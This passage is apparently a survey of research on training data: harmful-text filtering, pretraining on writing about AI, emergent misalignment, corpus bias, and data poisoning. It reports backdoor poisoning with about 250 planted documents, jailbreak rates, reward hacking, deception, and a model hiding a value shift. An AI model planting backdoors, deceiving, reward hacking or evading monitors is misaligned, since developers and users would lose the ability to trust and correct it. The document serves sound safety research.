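The benefit also depends on the later treatment. Adding 10% 4chan data lowered ToxiGen toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6 in models that then had ordinary fine-tuning, but from 38.9 to 27.5 in models trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Without steering, the two models complied with automatically optimised jailbreaks at similar rates, 80% and 82%. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. Anyone who downloads the 4chan model can turn the steering off, which leaves them with the more toxic of the two.

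### Rewriting harmful pages

A developer can also keep a harmful page's subject matter but change how the page presents it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. A language model rewrote the moderately harmful pages to add context. For example, it turned a page of postcards of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then essays on the ethics involved.

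Every model got the same safety post-training, after which all of them refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, since even harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and measured how often they complied:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
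| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues say the model couldn't respond well to harmful text because it lacked exposure to it. Losing the variety of the other pages could also have contributed. Models can still learn to refuse questions about subjects missing from their earlier training. Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions after a filter had removed medical text from their training data.

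The lowest compliance rate, about 8%, came from also marking harmful passages in the corpus with a special warning token. When the model writes, a program drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Models trained with the token only during fine-tuning complied about 30% of the time.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models first trained on such material at different points in pretraining. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, those trained only on safe text for the first 20% to 60% of pretraining often resisted harmful requests best. Introducing the material from the start worked better if the developer also planned to steer the models' output.

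### Writing about AI

A training corpus also contains a lot of writing about AI, from stories about killer robots to research on how a model might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry that if most of this writing describes misaligned systems, which act against the intentions of the people who build or use them, a model trained on it might behave like those systems when told that it is an AI. This possibility is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

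Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For one model, they used a list of terms to filter out writing about AI. They removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional rogue machine such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "large language model", as well as documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the mid-training ones, which they replaced by repeating other documents.

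The filter was deliberately broad. It caught, for example, a newspaper-style report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking.

For other models, the researchers left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the tokens. The documents were based on 2,671 test questions, each describing a high-stakes situation and offering an AI two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For every question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and a similar number in which it chooses badly, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

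The figures below show how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models were also instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Pretraining text | Base model, main questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, main questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
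| Unfiltered, with bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |
| Filtered, with good examples throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

The runs that added synthetic text at the end trained on an extra billion tokens after mid-training, half of them synthetic. Those 500 million synthetic tokens are about a tenth of the amount used in the runs that included synthetic text throughout.

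Good examples had a much larger effect than filtering. The effect largely survived post-training, and it also survived a further 730 million tokens of fine-tuning on programming and multiple-choice questions. Bad examples made the finished model less misaligned than the one without them if they appeared throughout training, but more misaligned if they came at the end. Tice and colleagues compare the first of these findings with Li's result on toxicity.

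Filtering alone lowered the average score across seven ability tests only from 49% to 48%. The average was 45% with good examples throughout training and 47% with good examples only at the end. The largest drops were 11 points each, on school science and everyday physical reasoning. Each training run cost about $35,000, so the team trained only one model per condition and can't tell how much of the loss is due to chance.

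### What the misalignment rates measure

A model that guessed between the two actions would have a misalignment rate of 50%. The unfiltered base model's rate of 44.7% is close to that, so it may reflect a poor understanding of the questions as much as bad habits learned from films. The researchers presented each pair of actions in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, and the unfiltered model favoured one position more than the other models did. The drop to 30.9% with filtering is therefore uncertain evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm. The 73.5% rate is firmer evidence that such writing can do harm in concentrated form, since guessing can't explain it.

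The good examples also resemble the test. Both describe an AI facing a dilemma from the AI safety literature, and even the textbook questions are of this kind. When the team tried fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind and steadfast AI companion, it worked much less well. The stories may have devoted too many tokens to plot and scenery, or a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a story to a question about its own shutdown.

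Ordinary training without Tice and colleagues' documents can reach similar rates. On the main questions, with the same instruction, two finished models from the Allen Institute, OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, chose the misaligned action 7.7% and 13.3% of the time, respectively. The synthetic text may mostly make up for weak post-training, whose safety examples covered misuse by users but not AIs that seek power or deceive their developers.

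### Whether good examples last

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added good examples in a different form, by inserting first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Harmful and harmless documents each made up half of this selection by token count. Each comment judges the preceding text against a written list of values. After a page that praises a fraud, for instance, the assistant might explain why the fraud was wrong. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training text.

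Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, chose better in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training if the comments were included from the start. Filtering out the harmful documents didn't produce this improvement, nor did adding the same comments only at the end. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. Adding the comments late was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

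This conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late examples work about as well as early ones. The tests may explain the conflict, because late training could teach a model the right answer in familiar dilemmas without changing what it does in new ones. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match the character in the comments.

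In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where good examples fail. They invented a job in which a model chooses crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit always led to the same choice, so the model could not tell from these examples which motive was right.

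When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

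The charter documents also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air obeyed two such rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% with the documents and 26% without. The effect was weaker still when the documents described those two rules but did not demonstrate them.

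Baines and colleagues note that companies may use better methods than theirs. A fictional shipping charter may also be easier to override than values that appear throughout a corpus.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Developers who use filters or good examples assume they can tell from a text's meaning what it will teach a model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose cats.

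No filter that judges meaning could catch this, because the lists contain nothing about cats. The trait seems to be carried by the few digits where the cat-loving teacher and an ordinary copy of the model would predict differently. When other researchers excluded those digits from training, the effect disappeared.

The effect is fragile, however. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it appeared for only four animals. Nief and colleagues traced much of this to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them:

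W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

W₀ is the original parameter matrix, α sets the strength of the change, and B and A are thin matrices that share a dimension r, called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes. Love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and love of eagles at rank 64, and both weakened at higher ranks. Love of dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters. They also found the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

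The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. One student model was fine-tuned on numbers from a wolf-loving model, under Qwen's standard system prompt. It then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

This makes accidental transfer less worrying for pretraining, which trains all the parameters on text from many sources. But LoRA may not be the whole explanation. Although OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as training the full model. If that is right, LoRA can't explain the strong results in OpenAI's models.

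### Bad code and bad advice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarises the study, the models then behaved badly on general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on flawed code that the user had requested for teaching.

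The teaching examples matter because they contain the same kind of flawed code but imply that a helpful assistant wrote it, rather than a treacherous one. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning selects the one most likely to have written the examples. A toxicity filter would pass both datasets, since neither contains abuse.

Later studies reproduced the effect, though not in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that training GPT-4o on flawed code raised its rate of deception by 23.1 percentage points and its misalignment on a broader test by 13.4 points. It also tested open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and those that behaved best at first tended to deteriorate most. It cites an earlier study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse*, alignment fell in all four models tested,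 including one with 397 billion parameters.

The effect also appeared in all four of Tice and colleagues' main models after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless sports recommendations. After training on the financial tips, the model that had seen good examples in pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. No version of the pretraining corpus consistently protected against the effect.

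### Removing bad text or outnumbering it

The case for removing text about bad behaviour is strongest when people will use a base model directly, or when an attacker can undo later training. Longpre and colleagues' filters cut toxic output, while Li and colleagues' method leaves the base model more toxic. But removal weakens the model's ability to recognise the behaviour, and in Maini and colleagues' experiment it made refusals less durable.

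Filtering out text about bad behaviour adds little once good examples are in the corpus. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the finished model had a misalignment rate of 9.3% on the main questions when good examples were added without filtering, and 7.3% with filtering as well. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, filtering raised the rate from 13.2% to 15.6%. The team still sees a use for removing certain facts, such as details of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model work out when it isn't being monitored.

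Outnumbering bad text with good text has larger measured benefits, but it can hide a problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models fine-tuned on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompt resembled the original coding examples, a substantial share of one model's answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. A developer who adds good examples therefore also needs to test the model in settings that resemble the bad ones.

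The content of the good examples may matter more than their number. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. The models became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training corrected their behaviour in conversation but not when they worked as agents. Documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character eliminated the broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues' documents showed AIs behaving well but did not address what one bad habit implies about the rest of a model's character, which may be why they gave no protection.

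Developers can combine the two policies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus, then training one copy of the model for safety and another for ability, and using both to teach a final model. Where the concern is a model's tendencies, the small datasets used after pretraining need at least as much scrutiny as the corpus. Baines and colleagues reversed the effect of 190 million tokens with 164 examples, and in the flawed-code experiments a search for bad behaviour would have found nothing in the harmful data.

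## How bias passes from a corpus into a model

Like the harm in the flawed code, bias can be hard to spot, because it can lie in the proportions of a corpus even when every page looks harmless. Here bias means a systematic difference, intended or not, in how a model treats or describes groups, languages or political positions. For example, a model is biased if it answers worse in Khmer than in English, or if it judges people by their dialect.

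A corpus can be biased because some groups write little of the text on the web, because its text repeats an unfair association, or because a filter removes one group's text more often than another's. Training can then make a small difference in the corpus larger in the model.

### Who is missing from the web

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 pages in C4, the cleaned sample of Common Crawl. Just over half were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India and fewer than one in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to who wrote a page, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in America.

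A few sites also supply much of the text that developers trust most. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The largest contributors were British and American news outlets.

Dialects can be nearly absent too. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier trained on tweets to look for it in 12 open corpora. The classifier found the dialect in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the subset chosen for educational value.

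Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents with the lowest classifier confidence, and in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with these features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and some of the rest came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model trained on C4 therefore gets few examples of the dialect, and many of those are imitations.

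### Associations that the text repeats

A model that predicts text well also learns which words tend to appear together, even when the association is unfair. Dodge and colleagues gave a question-answering model 294,000 multiple-choice questions, each comparing people from two ethnic groups. One asked whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver, but gave no information that could answer the question. The model tended to pick the Jewish person for good qualities and the Arab person for bad ones.

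C4, which supplied the model's pretraining text, had the same slant. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. The match between the corpus and the model is only a correlation, because nobody trained a second model on text without the gap.

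Models may pick up political leanings in the same way. According to Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues found that language models reflect the political bias of their pretraining text and carry it into tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured how much political text open datasets contain. They had two language models label samples of 145,000 to 474,000 documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

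| Dataset | Model trained on it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 7B | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (mid-training) | Olmo 3 7B | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations (fine-tuning) | Olmo 3 7B | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
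| Pairs of better and worse answers (post-training) | Olmo 3 7B | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

A separate check, based on the known leanings of news sites, also found more left-leaning text in the three datasets it covered.

The team then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. For each of eight policy issues, it compared the models' answers with the balance of documents in their training data:

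stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The data's stance on a policy is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. With 60 in favour and 20 against, the stance is 0.5. The correlation between the data's stances and the model's averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. According to Ceron and colleagues, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found a similarly strong correlation on issues from US Supreme Court cases.

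A high correlation does not show that each corpus shaped its own model. The stances of the pretraining and mid-training datasets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Anything else that pushes all models in the same direction could also produce a high correlation. Ceron and colleagues stress that they did not establish a cause. Establishing one would require an experiment in which researchers change the training text.

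### State-controlled media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, ran such an experiment with Chinese news. They collected about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and another 199,000 from an official app. They then searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of the dataset's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the articles. For some political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24% of the documents that mentioned them.

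Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were copies elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked the government and news sites would miss 88% of the material. Li and colleagues searched a similar collection for the web addresses of state outlets, a method that also misses copies. This may explain why they found that state outlets supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages.

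Waight and colleagues then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They then gave each version standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction, so training on Chinese text does not fully explain the result. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on random pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

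The effect would probably be smaller in a normal training run than in this experiment. Llama 2's original corpus had little Chinese text, and the new articles came late in training instead of being a small part of a large mixture.

The corpora of commercial models are secret, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same question in different languages. Nine research assistants found GPT-3.5's answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of pairs. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time. The team also tested how models described the governments of 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. The team reports that this pattern held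 for the newest models available when the paper appeared in May 2026. Patriotic writing by ordinary citizens could explain part of it, and the team accepts that each of its studies has other possible explanations.

State media matter most in languages with little other text. Li and colleagues identified 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. State outlets supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 1.0% of the Russian pages. A high share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda, since the 7.7% found for Norwegian Nynorsk came entirely from independent public broadcasters.

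In English, editorially controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came after editorially independent state outlets blocked web crawlers, which cut their pages several-fold. The effect on an English corpus is limited, since state media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of pages by 2025. The "controlled" label also covers outlets that don't belong to authoritarian governments, including Voice of America, which the database behind the study reclassified in 2025. Under the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

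State media can also influence a model through a search tool. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the models' answers moved closer to that country's claims.

### What filters remove

C4 excludes every page that contained any word from a blocklist of obscene, sexual or offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page and found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English but only 6.2% of those in the English associated with white Americans.

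Such a gap changes a group's share of the corpus. If the group wrote a share s of the documents, and the filter keeps a fraction k of them and a fraction m of everyone else's, then

new share = s × k / (s × k + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose 1,000 of a corpus's 10,000 documents are in African American English. A filter with the rates above keeps 580 of them and 8,442 of the other 9,000, so the dialect's share falls from 10% to 6.4%. A second filter with the same rates would lower it to 4.1% if its errors were independent of the first's. The first filter removes less than a tenth of the corpus, so a developer who checked only the total would see nothing unusual.

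Many of the pages filtered out of C4 were harmless. In a sample of removed pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, law and politics. The filtering was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

Quality classifiers can also be socially biased. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than a similar one about food, and writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not track how factual a news source was or whether a book had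 won a literary prize.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested whether filters meant to reduce harm also remove text about vulnerable groups. They surveyed 55 technical reports to see which filters developers use and rebuilt seven of them. They then took five samples of about 103,000 documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, found the named people in each, and looked up their gender and origin in a database derived from Wikidata. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed:

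| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
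| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Within each origin group, the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters make women more underrepresented, but the change is small by their own figures. C4's word list would lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText quality classifier would instead raise it to 24.7%, because it removes mentions of men more often.

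Some of the removals were intended. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The test covers only people with an entry in the database, so it doesn't measure how filters treat text written by ordinary members of a group.

Current pipelines rely less on word lists and more on classifiers, but the bias against dialect remains. Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters on web pages in African American English and in mainstream white English. Thirteen of them favoured the mainstream pages.

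Some developers also treat a quality filter as a safety filter. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open multilingual models, says the developers did not apply their toxicity filter to two collections of educational web pages because they considered the selection of those pages strict enough already. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Wikipedia-based quality classifier left at least nine-tenths of the harmful sentences in place, though they did not test an educational classifier. They also found that recent reports describe filtering only vaguely, if at all, which makes such assumptions hard to check.

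### Languages other than English

FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens of English, while FineWeb-2 has a little over 3 trillion words for all other languages, in 1,868 language-script pairs. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the part of a model's loss that depends on the amount of training data, D, is B/D^β. If β is 0.3, this part is about four times as large for a language with a hundredth of the text. Models carry over some of what they learn from one language to another, so the real gap is smaller, but speakers of languages with little text can still expect worse answers.

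Data selection can widen the gap between languages with a lot of text and those with less. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes how the Apertus developers chose their multilingual text. For the 20 languages with the most text, they used documents that a quality classifier had ranked highly. For the others, they used a random third of the available text.

*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained on English, worked poorly on Portuguese pages. The team therefore had GPT-4o rate Portuguese pages for educational value and trained its own classifier on the ratings.

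*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a similar method for an Arabic corpus. Its classifier, trained on 100,000 rated pages, was nearly as accurate as the English original, which was trained on 450,000. The Arabic classifier kept 136.9 billion words and a simpler fastText classifier kept 170.6 billion, but the model trained on the smaller selection did better across ten tests.

Both teams adapted FineWeb-Edu's instructions for rating pages, so their classifiers may handle the language well but still apply a standard designed for English. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) argues that educational value alone is not enough and describes a classifier that predicts several properties of a page at once.

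### What training amplifies

A model's output can be more one-sided than its corpus. Suppose that in a corpus, "she" follows "the nurse said that" 70% of the time and "he" follows it 30%. A model that has learned these frequencies and samples from them will also write "she" 70% of the time. If the developer makes it always choose the most likely token, it will write "she" every time.

Larger models often have stronger leanings. Waight and colleagues compared models' answers to paired questions about China. A language model acting as judge rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that political bias grows with the number of parameters. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was biased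 against far-right politicians in Arabic, while the 8-billion-parameter version had no significant bias against them. This may be because larger models learn more of the faint patterns in a corpus. But commercial models of different sizes may also differ in their data and post-training, so size may not be the cause.

Post-training can add to the slant. The example conversations used to post-train Olmo 3 contain less political text than its pretraining corpus, but that text leans further left. Ceron and colleagues found that the stance in these conversations was significantly stronger than in the pretraining and mid-training data on five of the eight policy issues.

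Dialect bias can also enter through reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English text and steered conversations towards mainstream English.

### Whether post-training repairs bias

Developers can argue that a biased corpus matters little if they correct the model afterwards. Post-training can change what a model says about a group, and Ceron and colleagues cite experiments in which further training made models slightly less left-leaning.

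A 2024 study of dialect prejudice by Hofmann and colleagues is the best-known evidence against relying on this. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that the models in the study described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named them, but judged the writer negatively when the prompt only contained text in African American English. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had post-training based on human ratings. A developer who tested these models only with questions about race would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

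*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) repeated the test with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning in standard American English and in African American English. The models still linked the dialect with negative stereotypes. The bias was stronger when the model compared the two tweets directly, and stronger still when the prompt named the dialects. Post-training had apparently taught models to be polite about race without removing their bias against the dialect.

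Fine-tuning the models to treat both versions of a tweet alike reduced the bias on some traits when a model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently in direct comparisons. Employers make such comparisons when they use a model to rank applicants.

Political slant can also survive standard post-training. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, the favourable answers about China came after such training. It was in English and did not aim at political balance, so a targeted effort might have done better. But developers have to know about a bias to target it, and they might miss this one if they tested only in English, because it was strongest in Chinese.

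### Why a balanced corpus is hard to define

A developer who wants to correct the corpus instead must first decide what share of it each dialect should have. The share of African American English could match its speakers' share of the American population, of English speakers worldwide or of the model's expected users, and these choices would produce very different corpora. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no choice is neutral and that a truly general-purpose corpus does not exist.

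Adding more text does not always help the group it is meant to represent. Deas and colleagues warn that adding text without the community's involvement could spread caricatures or expose private information. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that write mainstream English, so a model may need to understand a dialect well without using it.

Equal shares are just as contestable in politics. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what a corpus contains rather than include equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text, since giving every opinion the same room would mean including defences of Nazism. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) went further and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. It argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the surviving text does not reflect what people there think. Someone with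 different politics might say the filter itself introduces bias.

Even developers who agree on a goal may be unable to tell whether they have reached it. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), every model tested scored as left-leaning on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about political opinions. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports and compared the summaries with coverage from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. By that measure, Gemini leaned right and GPT slightly left. A developer who relied on the questionnaire might add right-leaning text to the training data of a model whose news summaries already lean right.

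Human judges disagree too. When Deas and colleagues asked their three annotators whether texts reinforced stereotypes, the annotators agreed no more often than chance would predict.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Dodge and colleagues suggest choosing sources with less biased text, and in their data Al Jazeera showed no gap in how it treated Arabs and Jews. But Li and colleagues' dataset labels Al Jazeera as state-controlled. Adding more of its articles would reduce the gap in a corpus's treatment of Arabs and Jews while increasing its share of state-controlled media.

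## How much of a corpus an attacker needs to control

State-scripted news reaches a corpus through millions of pages. An attacker without a government's resources can plant far fewer pages, so the risk from such attackers depends on how many it takes to change a model.

Data poisoning means planting material in a training set so that the model learns something the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure. Data poisoning doesn't require access to the training run, so anyone who publishes text on the web can attempt it.

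In the first such attack on a deep neural network, researchers added stickers to stop signs in a set of training images and changed the labels. The trained classifier then classified ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassified those with a sticker. This is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them. Attackers can also poison data without using a trigger, for example to make a model favour one company's products in every conversation.

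Researchers judge an attack mainly by its success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. They also check whether the model still works normally without the trigger and whether the behaviour survives further training.

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the corpus. The best-known study, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, used 0.1%. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer because their corpora are larger. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 260 million planted tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio, and 18 billion for Marin's 18-trillion-token run.

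### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 at the Chinchilla ratio and the other 36, which had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on half or twice that much text for their size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus and trained every combination three times.

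The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens has a perplexity of 50. Gibberish is harder to predict than ordinary prose, so its perplexity is higher. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to indicate noticeably garbled text.

Planting 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus at the Chinchilla ratio and 0.00016% of the largest model's. At the older figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model.

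The backdoor also took hold in each run after the model had seen a similar number of planted documents. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the planted text, but it also learns more from each example. The two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

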